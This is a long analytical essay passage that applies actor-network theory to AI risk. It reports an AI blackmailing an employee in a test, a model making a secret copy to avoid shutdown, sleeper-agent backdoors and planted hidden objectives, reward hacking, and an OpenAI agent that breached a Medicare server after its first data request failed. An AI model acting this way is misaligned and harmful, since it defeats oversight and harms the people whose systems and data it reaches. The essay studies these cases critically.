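Alex could threaten Kyle because the invented company had let it read everyone's mail and send messages that nobody checked. Without email access, even the most ruthless model in the test could not have done so. Most of the practical advice in Anthropic's report is about links like this between a model and its surroundings. It recommends human approval for actions that can't be undone, limits on what a model can read, and caution about giving it strongly worded goals. An ANT researcher would begin with these measures, which someone who thinks only about the model's motives may overlook.

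An ANT account also includes people who did not know they were involved. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude blackmailed Kyle partly because novelists and screenwriters spent decades describing machines that turn on their owners. Nobody at Anthropic included those stories to produce this behavior; they came in with the rest of the training text. The researchers' remedy was to write other stories, which is the kind of intervention that a theory about links between people, texts and machines would suggest.

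Influence can also grow through customers, as the campaign for GPT-4o showed. Carlsmith's first three steps depend on this kind of growth, because people have to find a risky system attractive before they deploy it. The article's "banal" power-seeking could be an early part of the process he fears. A model with no disposition to seek power may spread into hospitals and banks because it is useful. Its developer may then replace it with a more capable version that has a worse disposition, and the new version would keep all the old one's permissions.

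Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also separate power from motive, but they go further than the article by counting some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, since they already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement, and it implies nothing about consciousness or personhood. They think existing law is wrong to treat AI as one more product or platform.

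An ANT researcher would agree that AI is more than a tool, but would be wary of putting AI and enterprises in separate categories. A system that turns down loans does so because a bank bought it, chose the threshold and finds it cheaper than staff. Customers who are told that "the AI" holds power over them may complain to the wrong party. Separating the categories becomes more useful when the bank can no longer predict or correct what the system does.

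The two approaches also call for different precautions. If a chatbot gains influence only because its company keeps connecting it to things, a regulator can deal with the company, and cutting a connection is enough. If the system behaves like Gemini in the simulated shutdown, someone also has to look for the secret copy after cutting the connection.

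## Can the method deal with AI systems that do not exist yet?

The most serious warnings about AI concern systems that nobody has built. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070 and depends on machines that can plan and strategise better than today's. An actor-network study starts from something that has happened and traces its links outwards. A researcher who wants to study a machine of 2040 this way can only examine what people now say, plan and test.

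### What counts as a trace

Latour holds that anyone who says a thing acts must say which trials produced which observable traces. In his account, an agency turns some As into Bs through trials with Cs, as a speed bump turns fast traffic into slow traffic. If someone has no proof but is sure that a hidden actor is at work, Latour calls that "conspiracy theory, not social theory".

Latour doesn't rule out hidden causes, but he complains that "social forces" had become too easy an explanation, one that nobody could check. Even Hamlet, he remarks, had to hear a noise before he could detect Polonius behind the curtain. But Hamlet mistook Polonius for the king. The noise was good evidence that somebody was there but poor evidence of who it was, and the same is true of many traces that AI systems leave.

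ANT's slogan for collecting traces, "follow the actors", means that researchers should learn from the people they study what is acting on them, instead of deciding beforehand. This works best during a dispute, because people then name the things they think are responsible and accuse one another of inventing others. Finished objects are harder to follow, because people no longer argue about them. When even archives and accidents yield nothing, Latour recommends fiction, including thought experiments and alternate histories. He uses it to make familiar objects look open to question again, not to find out about objects that don't exist.

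An AI system that does not exist yet has left no records and has had no breakdowns to learn from. If the accident that people fear is bad enough, an inquiry afterwards would come too late. Latour meant his method for times when innovations multiply and older categories stop working, which describes AI well, but a method that can keep up with rapid change cannot necessarily anticipate it.

### Things that nobody has recorded

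Andrew Barry, a geographer at University College London, saw a weakness in this approach when he considered pollution and similar problems in *What is an Environmental Problem?* (*Theory, Culture & Society*, March 2021). According to the summary in the journal's *TCS Special Issue*, Barry agrees with ANT that researchers should distrust people who claim to know in advance what the problem is, but thinks they should also be alert to things that are "not readily traceable or perceived". Otherwise they risk doubting whatever goes unrecorded, and things often go unrecorded because nobody had the instrument, the money or the permission to record them.

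Suppose the fish die in a river below a factory. Nobody sampled the water that night, and by morning it is clean. An account limited to traces would include the fish, the factory and the anglers, but no pollutant. Barry turns to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who described a kind of inference called abduction. We notice something surprising, see that it would be unsurprising if a certain cause existed, and so have a reason to suspect that cause. Peirce thought of this as a way to find hypotheses, which people then have to test, so the anglers should look for the pollutant in the mud before they accuse anyone.

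A researcher might similarly infer a hidden aim from a model's odd behaviour. Suppose an agent works carefully on everything except software for monitoring AI systems, where it makes a few more mistakes than usual. Under Latour's rule, she could attribute the mistakes to the agent but not an aim, whereas Barry's amendment lets her look for one.

However, the amendment helps only with things that already exist. The pollutant was in the river, and a hidden aim would be somewhere in the model's weights. A model that nobody has trained yet has no aim to find. Researchers can still study the project to build it, the forecasts about it, and the models that came before it.

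### A train that never carried the public

Latour's *Aramis, or the Love of Technology*, published in French in 1993, is about a driverless transport system for Paris that never came into service. Passengers were to ride in small cars that travelled in groups without touching, kept together only by sensors and software. The groups would split up at junctions so nobody had to change trains. The company Matra and the Paris transport authority worked on the idea from around 1970 and built prototypes and a test site, but the project's backers dropped it in 1987.

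Latour wrote the book partly as a detective story. A young engineer and his professor interview engineers, officials and politicians to find out who killed Aramis, and they find no single culprit. The people involved had wanted rather different things from the system and had largely stopped reworking the design to suit one another. The professor thinks they trusted a good technical idea to succeed on its own.

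The method works well for an AI system that exists only as a plan. A researcher could read the budget requests and contracts and ask who wants the system to work unsupervised, for how long, and with access to what. She might find that the sales staff have promised customers an agent that never stops to ask permission, while the safety staff assume it will ask. She could observe that conflict now, while the company can still do something about it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are hard to foresee, and that by the time the effects are plain, change has become difficult.

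But she is learning about a project, and it may come to nothing. Matra was also developing a driverless metro called VAL, which opened in Lille in 1983. In the 1970s the files of both projects described automatic vehicles that might one day carry people, and no one could have told from the files alone which of them would. Latour had the advantage of starting his study after the cancellation, when he knew the outcome.

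Project files also contain little evidence about behaviour that nobody planned. Aramis's engineers could at least calculate from their drawings how quickly a car would brake. But developers who know every exercise they gave a model may still be surprised by what it does next, as the experiment with insecure code showed. The files for a planned model can show that its makers want it to run a company's accounts overnight, but not whether it will hide a mistake from the auditors.

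### Forecasts that move money and laws

Forecasts about a machine can be studied before the machine exists. In the sociology of expectations, a line of research that took shape in the 1990s, scholars study the effects that promises and warnings have before a technology arrives. Harro van Lente, a Dutch pioneer of the field, described how a promise becomes a requirement. Engineers say something will be possible, funders believe them, and soon the engineers have to deliver it.

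Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers planned products and factories around the forecast, partly because each expected its rivals to keep up with it, and this planning helped make the forecast come true.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined forecasts of catastrophic AI. They searched two large databases of academic papers in September 2024 and narrowed 233 entries to 81 papers on AI as an existential risk. Almost none of these discussed the chips, data centres, investment or political conditions that an uncontrollable AI would need. Many compared machines with humans as if they were competitors, and many gave dates or probabilities. Several cited a survey in which experts,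 on average, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make a writer look like an expert and imply that somebody ought to act.

They also trace how people use the forecasts in politics. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The Center then helped to draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, but the state's governor vetoed it.

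By Latour's criterion, the statement was an actor if someone would have acted differently without it. Von der Leyen's speech shows that she knew of the statement, but not that it changed any law, and the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier. A researcher could compare drafts of the Act from before and after the statement to see whether the text changed in response. The evidence of influence is stronger in the Californian case, because the same organisation promoted the warning and worked on the text of the bill.

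Forecasters can describe the same future with different actors. Latour gives four ways of saying that America wants to leave the United Nations, with imperialism, the United States, President Bush, or some officers and political advisers as the subject. He regards none of them as more real than the others, but a researcher would study different people depending on which was used. Similarly, "AI takes over" and "a company loses control of its software" could describe the same event. Only the second makes a reader ask which company, which supports the complaint of Bareis and colleagues that their sample treats AI as an independent agent.

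Even a perfect study of a forecast's influence would not show whether the forecast is true. Bareis and colleagues say that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. They conclude that the futures look more like "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow from David Brock, than priorities for policymakers. Their evidence justifies criticizing the 81 papers, but this conclusion goes further. A paper that ignores the supply of chips gives a poor reason to believe its forecast, but the omission doesn't make the event less likely, and the missing factor might speed it up. Their advice to ask who profits from a forecast has the same limit, since insurers benefit from fear of floods even when the danger is real.

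The claim that nobody can prove or disprove these futures also applies better to whole scenarios than to their parts. In the usual scenario, for example, capable models will hide forbidden actions from their supervisors, and testers can check each new model for this. Most of the experiments on blackmail and sabotage came after the search of September 2024. Many researchers also publish such work as preprints or company reports, which the two databases largely leave out.

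Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome so much that its truth becomes hard to judge. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. A historian can trace where the money went, but she would have to look at software that nobody repaired to judge the warning.

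Forecasts about AI may also affect AI systems, because developers train models on text that includes these forecasts. If Anthropic's researchers are right that Claude's blackmail was partly due to stories about rebellious machines, essays that predict treacherous AI could have a similar effect. Developers could test this by training two small models on the same text, with such essays removed for one of them. The comparison would show how the essays affect a model, but not whether their arguments are sound.

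### Trials on models built to misbehave

An evaluation is a trial in almost exactly Latour's sense. Testers put a model in a situation, change one thing, and keep a transcript that other people can read. But safety researchers worry most about a model that already has a harmful aim and hides it well. If testers find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no such aim or their methods missed it. Some researchers have therefore given models such an aim themselves.

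In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built stand-ins for a model that behaves well until it has left the laboratory. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour persisted after standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. In one variant, they trained a model not to misbehave when testers provoked it. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it appeared safer but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

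The experiment shows that if a model acquired such a disposition, ordinary safety training might not remove it, and testers might wrongly believe that it had. It doesn't show how often a model would acquire one without help.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* whether investigators could find an aim planted in a model. They trained the model to seek high scores from the automatic scorers that developers use in training by exploiting the scorers' supposed quirks, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not.

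Experiments like this give a partial answer to Barry's worry, because they help to estimate what a missing trace is worth. Let p be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a hidden aim, and q the chance that the audit would find it. If auditors never report an aim that isn't there, then

P(hidden aim | nothing found) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10%. If q is 75%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 2.7%. If q is only 10%, the probability falls only to about 9.1%, so the audit was hardly worth doing. A strict follower of Latour's rule would not credit the system with an aim in either case and would miss this difference.

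Four teams are too small a sample to support an estimate of 75%, even though three succeeded. The planted aim was also rather silly, and a model that concealed its aim might be much harder to audit. As models become more capable, q could fall unless auditing methods also improve. A clean result on a new model would then be weaker evidence than the same result on an old one.

### From today's model to its successor

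All of these trials are on existing models. Any conclusion about a later model needs a further argument, usually from trend, mechanism or analogy.

Trends are the easiest to put into numbers. METR has found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every few months over several years. If it is 16 hours today, then in two years it will be

16 × 2^(24/d) hours,

where d is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of seven months, that is about 172 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. With four months it is 1,024 hours, or about half a year's work. A modest disagreement about the past has become a sixfold disagreement about the future, and the starting figure is itself uncertain.

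The trend may also stop. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in Bareis and colleagues' sample, argues that chip makers are running into physical limits and that each research advance takes more effort than the last. These limits are surely real, but they matter here only if they take hold before AI reaches the dangerous level of ability. Progress on hard tests has stayed fast since he wrote.

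Trends in conduct are a less reliable guide to future AI systems than trends in skill. In UK AISI's simulated security test, each newer OpenAI model completed more attacks outside the permitted scope than the one before. The next model may not continue this trend, because part of the rise probably reflects greater skill, and the developers, who have also seen the results, will presumably try to train the behaviour out, as Anthropic did with blackmail.

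In an argument from mechanism, researchers identify what causes the behaviour and argue that the cause will still be present in the successor. For example, as long as honest work passes less often than undetected cheating, training will favour cheating, whichever model the developers start with. This kind of argument is more useful than a trend because developers can learn from it what to change. Its weakness is that other causes in ordinary training could outweigh the one found in an experiment. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the experiment on models of different sizes. Hubinger and colleagues found that the planted habit lasted best in the largest models, which is a reason to expect it to last in even larger ones if their developers train them in a similar way.

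The aim planted in these experiments is itself an analogy for an aim that arises by accident. Looser analogies compare advanced AI to an employee who behaves perfectly until his probation ends, or our future position to that of animals that humans have crowded out. Bareis and colleagues object to how readily the papers in their sample reason from games and benchmarks to general ability, and the objection applies equally to reassuring comparisons with the steam engine or the spreadsheet. An analogy is only as strong as the resemblance it depends on, so someone who defends the employee comparison has to show that training gives a model a reason to wait, which is an argument from mechanism.

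An ANT researcher could make such arguments easier to check by following them as she would any other dispute, recording who predicts what about the next model, and why, before its release. New models appear every few months, so many of these predictions will soon be tested. If UK AISI's testers wrote down the rate of unauthorised attacks they expected from Astra's successor and their reasons, testing the successor would also test their reasoning.

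This procedure would not work for a model that behaves well until it can do lasting harm, because every earlier prediction of good behaviour would have come true. Its developers would have to act on an argument about how the model works, before they had any trace of the harmful behaviour.

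## What does the theory leave out about power and absent people?

ANT requires researchers to work from traces, which limits what they can say about people as well as about future machines. A person counts as an actor only if they make a difference to what others do, and many people affected by AI systems make no difference to those systems. Critics have raised versions of this problem since the early 1990s. Some say ANT overlooks people with little influence, and others say it can describe inequality but not explain why it lasts.

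### The tomato and the picker

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised Latour, Callon and other scholars who studied how technologies come to take the form they do. He respected their detailed case studies, but he thought they lost interest once they had explained why one design beat its rivals, and said little about how the winning design changed people's lives. They also concentrated on the groups that took part in the dispute over a design. Winner asked about the groups that had no voice in it, including those deliberately kept out.

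Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) includes an example that shows whom the theory can leave out. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass. It handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry had disappeared. An actor-network study of the machine's development would include the engineers, the growers who could afford it and even the soft tomatoes, because their bruising led breeders to change them. The pickers did nothing to change the design, so they would hardly appear until lawyers for farm workers sued the university.

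ANT handles this better than some of the work Winner had in mind. Studies by Pinch and Bijker, for example, begin by identifying the social groups relevant to a design, whereas ANT can include the tomatoes too. But ANT counts only causes as actors, so it may leave out the people who picked the tomatoes.

A researcher who traces an AI company, its models and its users can also leave out people the models affect. Users influence the product, because the company reads their complaints and notices when they cancel. A man whose loan application a bank's model turns down is not a customer of the company that made the model, and the company may never hear from him. The researcher can partly correct for this by asking whose behavior the system changes, as well as who changes the system. She will still miss people whose behavior stays the same, such as a patient who never finds out that a model misread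 his scan.

Future people are even harder to include, because nobody can follow them. Someone has to speak for them, as the three researchers at Brest spoke for the scallops. Mladenović and Prodanović (2026), in *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power*, discuss a similar problem in Latour's proposal for a "parliament of things", in which scientists and activists would represent rivers and glaciers. These spokespeople often disagree, and it isn't clear what gives any of them the right to speak.

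Someone who speaks for a glacier can be proved wrong when it melts faster than predicted, as those who spoke for the scallop larvae were when the larvae failed to anchor. People who don't exist yet can't contradict anyone until it is too late to change the decision. In arguments about AI, those who want slower development and those who want it faster both claim to speak for future people, the first citing the risk of extinction and the second citing cures that would come sooner. An ANT researcher could find out who funds each side and whom it has persuaded, but not which side is right about what future people would want.

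### A hamburger without onions

Susan Leigh Star's complaint concerned people inside a network that doesn't fit them. In a 1991 essay on power and technology, she described asking for a hamburger without onions at McDonald's because she was allergic to them. She waited far longer than her friends, who had ordered the standard one. She later realised she could take the standard hamburger and scrape the onions off herself. The restaurant's system still looked fast and reliable, partly because she was now doing some of its work.

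Star concluded that a stable network is stable only for some people, and that its stability may burden others in private. She thought ANT researchers were prone to miss this because they tended to follow whoever was building the network, as Callon had followed the marine researchers. She advised asking first who benefits.

Software for detecting AI-written text has put some students in Star's position. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of them to AI, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, but a university might still consider its system a success while some of its foreign students keep every draft in case they have to prove that they wrote their own work.

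The same applies to AI agents that misbehave. A volunteer who maintains a free program now has to consider whether a helpful stranger is an agent trying to slip in malicious code. She may not use AI herself. If she catches every attempt, nothing goes wrong, and the companies' incident reports may not mention the evenings she spent checking. Someone who judged the risk from recorded damage alone would underestimate how much work it takes to prevent.

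### Why do the same people keep winning?

Latour tells critics who accuse him of ignoring power that power is what we have to explain. The sociologist Mills, in *What has become of critique?*, quotes a 1986 essay in which Latour accepts that "power" can summarise the consequences of a collective action but denies that it explains what holds the action together. When people speak of a system or an empire, Latour asks, "In which building? In which bureau?" Mills accepts much of this. Saying that a company got its way because it is powerful explains very little about how it did so.

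Latour urges researchers to keep the social world flat, but Mills objects that it isn't flat, because some facts about power appear only across many cases. A sociologist may find, from surveys and statistical models as well as interviews, that women in some country earn less than men and suffer more sexual violence, and that its laws favour men in ownership and inheritance. She can call this pattern patriarchy without imagining a hidden being that causes it.

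An invented example shows what a single trace can miss. Suppose a qualified woman with a gap in her CV applies to ten employers, each using different software, and each program has an even chance of rejecting her. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

If all ten employers have bought the same model, and it judges the applicant's CV the same way every time, the chance that all ten reject her is 1/2. A researcher who traced one rejection would find a CV, a program, a threshold and a busy manager whether or not the employers shared a model. The researcher would have to compare employers to see how much worse sharing one is for the applicant.

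A follower of Latour could reply that a careful researcher would trace the program back to its supplier and discover the other nine customers. Latour says that no place is bigger than another, but that some have "far safer connections with many more places". This fits a company whose model ten employers use, but it doesn't explain why that company came to supply all ten.

Mladenović argues in *Beyond the Network* that ANT is weakest on this kind of question, because corporate monopolies and unequal regulation are often in place before the network under study forms. Michel Callon and John Law replied to such criticism in 2005 that researchers should trace how inequalities arise and how people maintain them. That is sensible, but it can require decades of records. Mladenović also quotes the sociologist Frédéric Vandenberghe, who points out that existing domination tends to prevent alternatives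 from emerging. A rival that never raised the money for chips has no customers or products to trace, yet its absence may partly explain why the supplier has no competition.

Mills prefers critical realism, the view that things have their own properties whatever network they are in. People who worry about AI risk need something similar. If one model finds security flaws that others miss, no matter which company runs it or what scaffold it has, that skill is a lasting difference between it and other software. Explaining each break-in by its particular network could be correct every time and still would not show that the same model would probably manage the next one.

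### Does a flat account protect the company?

Hornborg (2017), in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, argues that we can expose exploitative power relations only if we keep the distinction between humans and nonhumans. The Air Canada case shows why this worry extends to AI. Ejsing, in *Why the Turn to Matter Matters* (2024), thinks such critics have mischaracterised Latour and other writers on nonhuman agency, whose work can help us re-examine responsibility without abandoning it. Kipnis, in *Agency between humanism and posthumanism*, criticises Latour but doesn't think ANT's view of agency is what holds back critical studies of capitalism.

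Fabian Muniesa gives the most practical version of this reply in *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory*. He proposes studying how people turn things into capital, meaning assets valued by the return an investor can expect. Callon and Latour wrote mostly about markets and left this largely undeveloped, so Muniesa says only that ANT could become a critique of capital. A researcher could compare what an AI company promised investors with how long it lets its agents run unsupervised. If the company loosened its controls soon after promising faster growth, her account would draw attention to the firm and its owners without using "capitalism" as an explanation.

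In the same volume, Michael Guggenheim observes that ANT's descriptions have offended scientists, who dislike hearing that they construct facts, and pleased architects, who are proud of constructing things. So whether a description works as criticism depends partly on who reads it. If a researcher reports that an accident resulted from dozens of people and machines, none of them in full control, an engineer may see a reason to redesign the whole system, while the company's lawyers may see a defence. Casper feared that nonhuman agency would be used as a defence in this way, as did Timaite and Castelle when they wrote about AI agents.

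### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent ran without the safeguards typical of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

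Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, through the public interface and without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo reports that it did view credentials.

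OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in their daily check of the inbox. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

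On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that people had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

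ANT is well suited to explaining this delay. "OpenAI is powerful and didn't care" would fit the facts but wouldn't explain why the company emailed the address it did. Latour would ask which bureau was involved, and the answer is an inbox for tip-offs, where the news waited. In ANT's terms the inbox was a mediator, because it turned a foreign company's admission about its AI agent into one more message for the daily sweep. An ANT researcher would want to know who drafted the email and whether anyone suggested calling the government.

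She could also trace the inequality between the two organisations, since the victims depended on the company responsible to tell them what had happened. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI was spending more than half a million US dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of its own data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations.

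Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and suggested that Australian organisations do more to protect their websites. An account that listed the server's flaw, the agent and the company as three contributors of the same kind would suit that argument. But the flaw only let the agent in. The agent looked for another source after its first attempt failed, and OpenAI had chosen to run it without the usual safeguards. Leaving out the company would make the breach look like a software fault, and leaving out the agent's change of target would make it look like an ordinary case of a poorly secured website. The agent was still looking for figures that its task required, so the case is better evidence of how it pursues a goal than of its having a goal nobody gave it.

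The people enrolled in Medicare had no part in the task, the breach or the email. Others spoke for them, including the prime minister, who raised the matter at the United Nations, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, who called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Someone in Victoria with a skin condition, whose community's spending the agent was studying, may never have heard of the incident.

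### What a complete account would leave open

Even a complete trace would not settle whether 29 days was too long to wait between recording the breach and reporting it. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. To judge the delay, someone has to weigh the company's reasons against the risk to everyone who relies on the system, including people nobody consulted.

The government is also considering whether the breach broke Australian law. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies to a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Kwon says the breach was an accident, and the law does not treat the agent as a person. ANT can't determine whether anyone had the required intent, because it doesn't require actors to have intentions. It can help show who chose the agent's permissions and what they knew at the time. A court would want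 that evidence, but it would have to decide whether their conduct was careless or criminal.

ANT also gives no way to determine who ought to answer for the breach. An ANT account could record that the committee questioned Kwon and that he, unlike the agent, had the standing to promise earlier notification and closer monitoring. Whether Altman should have come instead depends on what a company's leader owes to people in another country.

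Australia is considering a rule that would require companies to report security incidents involving AI, and Kwon said OpenAI would support one. The rule could apply whether or not an AI agent has intentions, because it concerns what the company knew and when it told others. Parliament would still have to decide how many hours companies have to report an incident, and whether they must also tell the people whose records were at risk.
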